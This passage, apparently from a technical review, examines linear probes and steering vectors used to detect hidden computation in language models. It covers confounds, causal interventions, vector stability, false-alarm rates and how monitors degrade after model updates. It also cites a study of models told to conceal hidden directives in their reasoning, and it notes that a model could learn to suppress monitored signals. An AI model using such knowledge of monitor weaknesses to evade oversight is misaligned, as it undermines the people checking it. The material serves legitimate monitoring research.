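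Shuffled labels don't reveal a confound, however. A detector that responds only to the words "do the sum" would score 1.0 on the real labels and 0.5 on shuffled ones, which looks like perfect selectivity. Finding the confound takes a baseline that uses only the text, such as Ivanova and colleagues' word-frequency classifier. *Excess Separability* requires the strongest classifier that a researcher can build from the surface differences. If one set of prompts asks for copying and the other for copying plus a sum, that classifier will also score 1.0. The detector may still be responding to the sum, but the experiment can't show that it is.

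Matched prompts make the baseline weaker. "Work out the sum and ignore the riddle" and "Work out the riddle and ignore the sum" contain the same words, so a word count can't separate them. A language model given the prompts still could, because the instruction determines the label. A detector can do better than that language model only on runs where the model being studied doesn't follow the instruction, and labelling those runs requires other evidence. For example, the researcher could ask for the sum straight after the copying, although the model might not work it out until asked.

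A claim about a particular value also needs a copy ceiling, which should be computed from every number in the question and, where the model is about to answer, the answer itself. For probes on filler tokens, this ceiling would show how much of the accuracy the question alone could explain.

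## Whether the model uses the direction that was detected

A linear probe is trained to predict labels, separately from the model, so it can detect a value that the model's later layers don't use, as happened with the country in Merin's prompts. To test whether the model uses a detector's direction, a researcher can change the activation along that direction and check whether the output changes as predicted.

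### Adding, clamping and projecting out

Let u be the detector's direction, scaled to length 1, so that h · u is the projection score. There are three common interventions:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Adding | h + αu |
| Clamping | h + (m − h · u)u |
| Projecting out | h − (h · u)u |

Clamping sets the score to m, the average score of the other class. In the earlier steering-vector example, u was (0.6, 0.8) and the average scores were 6.4 with the silent sum and 1.4 without it. One run with the sum had the activation (4, 3) and a score of 4.8. Clamping its score to 1.4 gives (1.96, 0.28), and projecting out u gives (1.12, −0.84), which scores 0. Adding u with α = −3.4 has the same effect on this run as clamping, but it lowers another run's score from 7.6 to only 4.2, whereas clamping would lower it to 1.4.

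If adding a direction produces the expected behaviour, the later layers respond to that direction. But the model may never use it in ordinary runs, because a large addition can have effects that natural activations don't. Clamping is a stricter test because it moves each run only as far as a typical run of the other class. Projecting the direction out tests whether the model needs that component, but it sets every score to 0, which may be abnormal, since the copy-only runs in the example score between 0.6 and 2.0. Setting every score to the overall average, 3.9, removes the same information with less risk of creating an abnormal score.

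The prediction should be as specific as possible. If an edit changes the hidden 35 in the Mozart question to 40, the answer should become 133 when the question adds 93 and 138 when it adds 98. An edit that only made "133" more likely would fail the test that adds 98.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They used mean-difference directions to change the activation at a written state without changing the text. Under two sets of rules, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits with the same number of dimensions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions,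 although the state wasn't hidden, since the model had written it down.

### What to compare a push with

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations disrupts the model, and some disruptions look like the intended effect. The usual control is to add a vector of the same length in a random direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with the detector's direction, so adding it barely changes the detector's score. If random vectors work equally well, the effect comes from the vector's length rather than its direction.

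A vector that steers a model effectively can be much longer than the typical difference between the model's activations on different prompts. Shih and colleagues also studied function vectors, which are averages of a model's internal values that make it perform a task such as translation. They chose one task in Qwen and one in Llama where steering worked well. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled ones, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. At full length, the vectors had 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the last token's activation at every remaining layer. When scaled down to the length of that typical difference, they had 0.7% and 1.7%.

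A random direction can also be too weak a comparison. In Qwen, the random direction produced 18% of the reference effect and the function vector produced 54%, but three other directions of the same length, including a function vector for a different task, produced 61–67%. In Llama, none of the comparison directions produced more than 9%. A test of a vector for silent sums should therefore compare it with vectors for other properties, such as silent letter counting, as well as with random ones.

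A test that uses more random directions can also reach a lower p-value. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500, which allows a p-value as low as 1/501, or about 0.002, far lower than Sahoo and colleagues could reach with 20.

### The carry digit

In adding 47 and 38, 7 + 8 makes 15, so a 1 carries into the tens column. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained logistic probes to read such carries in two training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The carry was hidden only until the model wrote it as part of its working. At the last token of the prompt, the probes read the incoming carry with 71% and 74% accuracy, averaged over layers. Always guessing the more common value would give 57%.

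Dalton then set the probe's score to the average for the opposite carry, at one token and one layer at a time. In each of the 73 test problems, flipping the carry should change a single digit of the answer, as when 47 + 38 becomes 75 instead of 85. Dalton measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted wrong answer relative to the right one, and compared it with the effect of equally large shifts along three random directions perpendicular to the probe's. The difference was 0.004 in one model and −0.002 in the other. The confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than about 1.2% in the odds of the predicted answer.

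However, the probes themselves were weak. A carry occurs when a weighted sum of the digits reaches a threshold, so a linear probe could predict it perfectly from copies of the digits. By Merin's standard, the copy ceiling is therefore 100%, and an accuracy of 74% is no evidence that the model had computed the carry at that token. Each probe was also trained on at most 192 problems, in 4,096 dimensions, so much of its direction may be noise.

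But a poor direction can't be the whole explanation, because broader interventions failed too. Dalton trained a method to find the part of the activation that carries over the carry when swapped between two problems. Swapping the part it selected, about half of the dimensions, produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 test pairs. Replacing the entire activation at layer 27 of 32, at the eight tokens before the column's calculation, never produced the predicted answer.

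The model may have been reading the carry from its written working. When Dalton blocked attention to the step that applied a carry, the digit in that column changed about as often as when he blocked a random step. In the fully trained model, also blocking the preceding step, where the carry was worked out, changed the digit more often than blocking a random pair of steps. Blocking both steps disrupted other digits as well, so the effect isn't specific to the carry. Still, the result shows how a model can depend on information even when blocking one copy of it has about the same effect as blocking a random step.

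### Directions for correct reasoning

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tried to use a detector of correct reasoning to improve a model's reasoning. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines up to six numbers to reach a target and writes out every step, including any backtracking. The model solved 71% of the puzzles. Linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the working. By then the outcome is mostly clear from the text, so the weaker early signal is more relevant to hidden computation.

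The researchers steered the model with probe weights, with mean differences, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. These are some of the results from steering the model's attention heads on 256 puzzles:

| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all heads | 3 | 7 |

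No setting in this comparison corrected more than five answers, although about 74 of the 256 would have been wrong at the model's usual accuracy. Reversing the mean difference had no consistent effect, and the main effect of steering more often was to turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

The directly optimised vectors are the most informative of the three, because they don't depend on a detector. Their failure suggests that a poor choice of direction isn't the only problem. Each failed puzzle needs a different calculation, and a single vector added to every puzzle can't supply them all. The model might still use a signal of correctness for something else, such as deciding when to backtrack. Steering changed how often it backtracked, but not consistently.

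Two other studies had similar results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One trained adapter earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering (r = −0.002). Steering therefore won't necessarily work best on the runs that a monitor flags most confidently.

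### Steering when the logit lens finds nothing

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected steering to fail where the logit lens couldn't find the answer, but it sometimes worked. He built function vectors for 12 short tasks, such as giving an antonym or a capital city, in six models. Each vector was the average activation after correct examples minus the average after incorrect ones. He counted steering as successful if it gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and the lens as successful if, at some layer, it ranked the answer's first token in the top ten more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering in 10, only the lens in three, and neither in one.

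The clearest case was capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering reached 88% accuracy, but the lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than its answer. The results fit this conclusion, but they don't show that the model had an answer that the lens missed. Without steering or examples, the model got only about 8% of the capitals right, so there may have been no answer to find. The model may have started the computation only when the vector was added.

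The scoring also favours steering. A steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first five tokens, but the lens test checks only for the answer's first token. With steering on, the lens still found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own scores for the next token, so it should have found "Paris" there if the steered model was about to write it. Either the model usually wrote something else first, or the test looked for a different token, such as one without the leading space. In Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's success on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8% for one prompt wording.

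Nadaf didn't test a trained probe, so "not decodable" here means only that the logit lens didn't recover the answer. A detector for the task might have worked even where the logit lens failed.

The vectors transferred well between prompt wordings. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task and tested each vector on the other seven. In the base Llama model, the average accuracies were:

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
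|---|---|---|
| Plural | 85% | 89% |
| Antonym | 74% | 74% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% |
| Capital city | 67% | 63% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |

These figures use the best layer and strength for each test, so they are somewhat inflated. The cosine similarity between vectors from two templates barely predicted transfer, explaining at most 1.1% of the variance beyond what the task explained. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and steer about equally well. Even when steering transfers well, detection may not, because new wording can make a detector's threshold useless.

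### Reasoning vectors on GSM8K

Probe weights can sometimes steer a model on a task they weren't built on. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for deduction, induction and abduction. The positive examples came from prompts that led to correct reasoning and the negative ones from weaker prompts that led to failure. They used the probe weights to steer Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They also tested refined vectors, which they had trained to share information across the three kinds of reasoning:

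| Steering | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.26% | 76.26% | 76.26% |
| Probe weights | 78.31% | 77.75% | 78.24% |
| Refined vectors | 79.37% | 78.33% | 78.62% |

Every vector raised accuracy, but the gains were small. A gain of two percentage points is about 26 of the 1,319 questions in the standard test set, and an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. On the deduction task itself, probe weights raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the model always chose its most likely next token, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers averaged over five sampled answers.

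It's also unclear what the vectors changed. The original three were nearly at right angles to one another, yet they improved GSM8K scores by similar amounts. They may all encode something general, such as the careful style that the stronger prompts encouraged. The only baseline was the unsteered model, and in the retry test by Sahoo and colleagues, random directions of the same strength produced most of the apparent gain. If random directions can't match these vectors, the result would show that the probes found directions that affect mathematical reasoning, but not that the model normally uses them to deduce or generalise.

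### Different directions for detecting, steering and silencing

Detecting a property, steering it and deleting it to stop the behaviour may each need a different direction. In the earlier two-number example, Δμ = (2, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25). If the model's later layers depend only on the first number, the best steering direction is (1, 0), but the best detector is still the discriminant, (0.5, 4), because the second number is less noisy. For a push of the same length, steering along the mean difference has 89% of the effect of steering along (1, 0), while steering along the discriminant has only 12%.

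Projecting out (1, 0) would stop the later layers from reading the property, but researchers rarely know which direction those layers read. Projecting out the mean difference doesn't require knowing this, because it makes the class averages equal. Projecting out the discriminant shrinks the gap in the first number only from 2 to 1.85, so the model would behave almost the same. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

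Projecting out the mean difference can also fail to silence a computation if the difference includes a confound. Suppose doing a sum silently changes the activation by (0, 1) and the instruction to do it adds (3, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 1). When the model does the sum without that instruction, projecting out this direction leaves 90% of the change in the second coordinate.

Sadeghi and Becker provide the best evidence that the best directions for detection and steering differ, though their evidence concerns truthfulness and sentiment. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds evidence from deleting sparse-autoencoder features, which it ranks by their importance to a truth probe and to the model's own true-or-false output. Deleting features that ranked highly for both changed the model's answer on 13% of statements when 16 features were deleted and 27% when 54 were. Deleting features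 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. So most of the effect comes from features that the model also relies on, but the probe's other features still have some effect.

In the medical study, a probe could detect the failures, steering didn't correct them, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* estimates that 88% of the signal used for steering overlaps with computation the task needs, so the drop in accuracy may reflect general damage to the model's medical reasoning.

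A single direction can sometimes be good enough for two of the jobs, detection and steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to parts of the activation space that strongly affect the model's output. The restricted probes steered much better, especially in early and middle layers, and their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. None of these studies compares all three jobs on a silent calculation.

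### After a failed intervention

When projecting out a direction changes nothing, the next step is to train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe still works, the edit did not remove the information, and the model may still be using it. *Refit the Probe* therefore states in its full title that deleting a single direction is not a test of necessity. If the new probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form or at another token, or a later layer may compute it again.

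The intervention may also miss its target for technical reasons. If a probe was trained on standardised activations, researchers need to divide each weight by the standard deviation of the number it multiplies before projecting out the direction. In the two-number example, skipping this step would delete a direction about 14 degrees away from the one the probe uses. *Refit the Probe* describes another mismatch at the final layer of a Pythia model, where the probe read activations after the final normalisation step but the edit changed them before it.

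A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 50% chance that the model uses a detected direction. If the model uses it, an intervention with good controls succeeds only 40% of the time, because researchers often choose the wrong layer, token or strength. If the model doesn't use it, the intervention still appears to succeed 4% of the time. A success then raises the probability that the model uses the direction from 50% to 91%, while a failure lowers it only to 38%.

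## How stable the vectors and the detectors are

Steering vectors and detectors can fail in several ways, and each needs its own test. A steering vector can be almost the same for every sample of prompts but still shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on some inputs. A detector that ranks runs well can still produce mostly false alarms in use, or stop working when a developer updates the model.

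### Building the same vector from new prompts

A researcher can test whether the choice of prompts matters by building the vector again from different prompt pairs and computing the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A cosine near 1 means the choice barely changes the vector's direction.

Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, ran a version of this test on a vector for concealment. Both prompts in each pair gave the model a directive, such as to recommend a particular investment, and one of them also told it not to mention its instructions in its reasoning. The researchers drew 500 random subsets of each size and compared each subset's vector with the vector from all the pairs. The last column is an estimate from the formula below:

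| Pairs in subset | MiniMax-M2.5, against all pairs | Qwen3-14B, against all pairs | MiniMax-M2.5, two separate sets (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the vector stabilizes well before 40 pairs. This is fair for Qwen but overstates the stability for MiniMax, because each subset is compared with a full set that contains it, which raises the cosine similarity. When they split 40 MiniMax pairs into two non-overlapping halves, the vectors from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.82–0.88.

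The earlier breakdown of an activation difference into s + c + eᵢ explains the gap. Let r be the average squared length of the pair-specific part, eᵢ, divided by the squared length of the shared part, s + c. If the eᵢ are independent, vectors from two separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of about

1/(1 + r/n)

while a subset of n pairs and the full set of N have a cosine of about √((1 + r/N)/(1 + r/n)). With r = 3.3 and N = 80, the second formula matches all the MiniMax figures to within 0.01. The first then gives 0.86 for two halves of 20 pairs, in line with the measured range. Reaching 0.95 between separate sets would take about 63 pairs in MiniMax but only about 13 in Qwen, where r is about 0.7.

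Other properties need more pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, ran a similar test on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality and behaviour, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For most datasets, the vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector built from 500 pairs, and using 150 pairs raised the similarity above 0.95. Because the number of pairs needed varies by property, someone building a vector for silent sums would have to repeat the test.

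A stable vector can still be wrong. Adding pairs doesn't shrink the confound, c, so a vector that consisted entirely of confound would pass the test. In the thesis, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets when the prompts included instructions to show or avoid the behaviour and Braun recorded activations before the answer. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. The instructions were shared by all the pairs and probably added the same difference to each, which would make the vector stable without making it more accurate. Noël's vectors for test announcements had the same weakness, since they agreed almost perfectly between tasks but poorly between wordings.

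Cosine similarity can also mislead when the vector is a detector, because it ignores how much the activations vary in each dimension. In the earlier example, two numbers have variances of 4 and 0.25 within a class. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but their scores have a correlation of 0.97, while (0, 1) and (0.3, 1) have a cosine of 0.96 and a score correlation of 0.64. A better test, for both mean differences and trained probes, is to score the same held-out runs with both versions of the vector and compare the scores.

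### The same push on different inputs

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model, and added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured how steering changed the gap between the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour and its score for the other answer. In several datasets, steering shifted this gap in the wrong direction for nearly half the questions.

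Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data between A and B and between "Yes" and "No", but some vectors still worked better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing the data can't make the later layers respond equally to steering towards either letter.

They also changed the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly still worked, though usually less well. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

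Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined the same kind of failure in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the same 36 datasets as the thesis. They built each vector from 250 pairs, tested it on 500 other questions, and repeated this with seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors from every kind of prompt had a positive effect on average, but the effect was negative for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

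A vector with no consistent effect would move about half the questions each way, so a share of 50% doesn't have to mean that the vector strongly reverses the behaviour. A small change in the scores may also leave the model's answer the same. But in some datasets, Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of questions, one of which moved clearly in the wrong direction, so some of the reversals are more than noise.

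The type of training prompt mattered less than the dataset. Cosine similarities between vectors built from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker and sometimes negative, according to the thesis, so knowing that one vector reverses a particular question does little to help predict how another vector for the same behaviour will affect it.

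In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, carry a task from worked examples into a prompt without examples. The third, DoLa, contrasts the output probabilities from different layers. None of the three adds a mean difference between examples with and without a behaviour, so the study doesn't replicate the two above. DoLa raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. A result from one or two models is weak evidence that a steering method works in general.

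### Predicting where steering works

Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets that scored higher on two measurements. The first is the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. If the differences point in many directions, no single vector can suit all of them. The second is the separation between the two classes along the mean difference, measured in standard deviations.

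The lengths of the activation differences show how large the disagreement can be. In the thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The square of this ratio is roughly 1 + r, so r was about 3 in the most steerable datasets and above 15 in the least steerable. By the earlier formula, vectors from two separate sets of 40 pairs would agree at about 0.93 when r is 3 and at most 0.73 when r is above 15. So a behaviour whose vector changes a lot with the choice of pairs is also likely to be hard to steer.

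This prediction works when comparing behaviours under one kind of training prompt, but not when comparing kinds of prompt, since adding instructions raised the agreement between pairs without improving steering. A researcher who rewrote the prompts for silent sums until the differences agreed might only make the confound more uniform.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens instead. For each set of prompts with one-token answers, Billa measured how often the lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer, then tested mean-difference vectors that pushed the model towards a chosen answer. Across 24 sets with two possible answers each, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, lens accuracy was high for continents, and steering raised the probability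 of the chosen continent by 0.77. For whether a number is odd or even, lens accuracy was below 5% and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

The correlation depends on comparing similar tasks. On five sets that differed in format and number of answers, it was only 0.18 and not significant. Nadaf also found cases in which steering worked even though the lens found nothing, but his vectors encoded a task, such as naming a capital, while Billa's encoded one particular answer. The lens would plausibly predict success better for Billa's vectors, since both the lens and the steering test concern the score of a single token.

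These methods predict which behaviours or layers will steer well, but not which inputs steering will fail on. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes work by Fan and colleagues that tries to predict these failures from activations early in the model's response, for combinations of prompt, concept and steering strength within a single chat setting.

Most of these findings apply only to steering. Whether steering works depends on how the later layers respond, but a projection score doesn't involve those layers, so a question may get the right score even if steering moves its answer the wrong way. The separation between classes also applies to detectors, because it measures how well the mean difference works as one. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a separation of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a separation of 2 to 0.92. The mean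 difference is therefore likely to be a poor detector too for the behaviours that steer worst.

A trained probe might still detect such a behaviour, but the thesis gives only weak evidence for this. A logistic probe and a Fisher discriminant separated the classes with little or no overlap, even on datasets where the mean difference did badly. However, Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate its training data even if it would fail on new questions.

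Billa's results raise a similar doubt. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, steering had no effect, but a small neural network trained on the activations recovered more than 70% of the answers. The network may have computed the answers itself, since it could already predict the next item in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" at layer 1. Its success at layer 15 therefore may not mean that a detector would work at layers where steering fails.

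### How many alarms are right

Suppose a detector catches 90% of runs with hidden computation and flags 1% of ordinary runs, and one run in a thousand contains the hidden computation. In a million runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With hidden computation | 1,000 | 900 |
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are right, which is a precision of about 8%. In general, if a share p of runs contains the target, and the true and false positive rates are t and f, then

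precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

An alarm from this detector still raises the probability of hidden computation from 0.1% to 8%, so it could be useful for choosing runs to inspect more closely, but it would be a poor reason to block a response automatically. If one run in a hundred contained hidden computation, the same detector would have a precision of 48%.

When the target is rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more cases does. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Measuring a rate that low takes many ordinary runs, because only about one in 1,000 would score above the threshold. Even at a rate of 1%, only about ten in 1,000 would, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage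 points.

The detector in this example is also better than most of those in the published tests. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, catching 90% of cases at a 1% false positive rate requires an AUROC of about 0.995. A detector with an AUROC of 0.97, which is typical of Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness detectors, would catch about 63% at the same false positive rate, and precision would fall to 6%. These figures also assume that the threshold's false positive rate stays the same, but it often changes on a new task.

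### After the model changes

A threshold can also fail when the task stays the same but the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained logistic probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probe and threshold to a later version of the model. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one and stayed between those limits in seven. Two of the comparisons show how little AUROC reveals about this:

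| Update | AUROC | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.01% → 15.12% | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | fell by about 95% | 74% → 37% |

After the first update, the probe caught twice as many harmful prompts but also raised many more false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, its precision would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%. After the second update, it raised very few false alarms but missed most harmful prompts.

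This problem is fairly easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false positive rate to within 4% of its target in the nine comparisons where they report it. Resetting the threshold requires no new labels, but it doesn't improve a probe whose ranking has become worse.

Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that fine-tuning a model often makes probes worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones. Duan trained logistic probes for four properties (harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal) at six layers of two models, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning with small adapters, but in only 1–3% after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less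 precisely to save memory. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information and 8% for refusal.

Shire and Kim saw much smaller changes in AUROC, even though many of their updates involved far more training than a small adapter. One possible reason is that they averaged activations over tokens and reported results for the layer that had worked best before the update, while Duan read only the last token and included all six layers. The studies also tested different properties, and personal information accounted for nearly half of the large drops in Duan's study.

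Two other studies found a similar decline. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 0.08–0.10 in AUROC after the model was trained on refusals, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training of the model.

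The information usually remains in the activations even when the old direction stops working. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The original probe often still worked after Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

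A map that restores the ranking may still leave the threshold wrong. When Shire and Kim fitted such maps with ridge regression, AUROC held up, but the false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. A probe repaired this way therefore also needs its threshold reset.

All of these studies used trained probes to detect properties other than hidden computation. A mean-difference vector also depends on the model's activations keeping their old directions, so it could fail in the same way. It isn't known whether it would last longer than a trained probe. A model might also learn to suppress the signal a detector reads, and error rates measured beforehand would then no longer apply.

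For silent sums, a researcher could easily rebuild either detector after each update by rerunning the original prompts. But they would need to check the labels again, because the updated model may follow an instruction to work silently more or less often than the old one.
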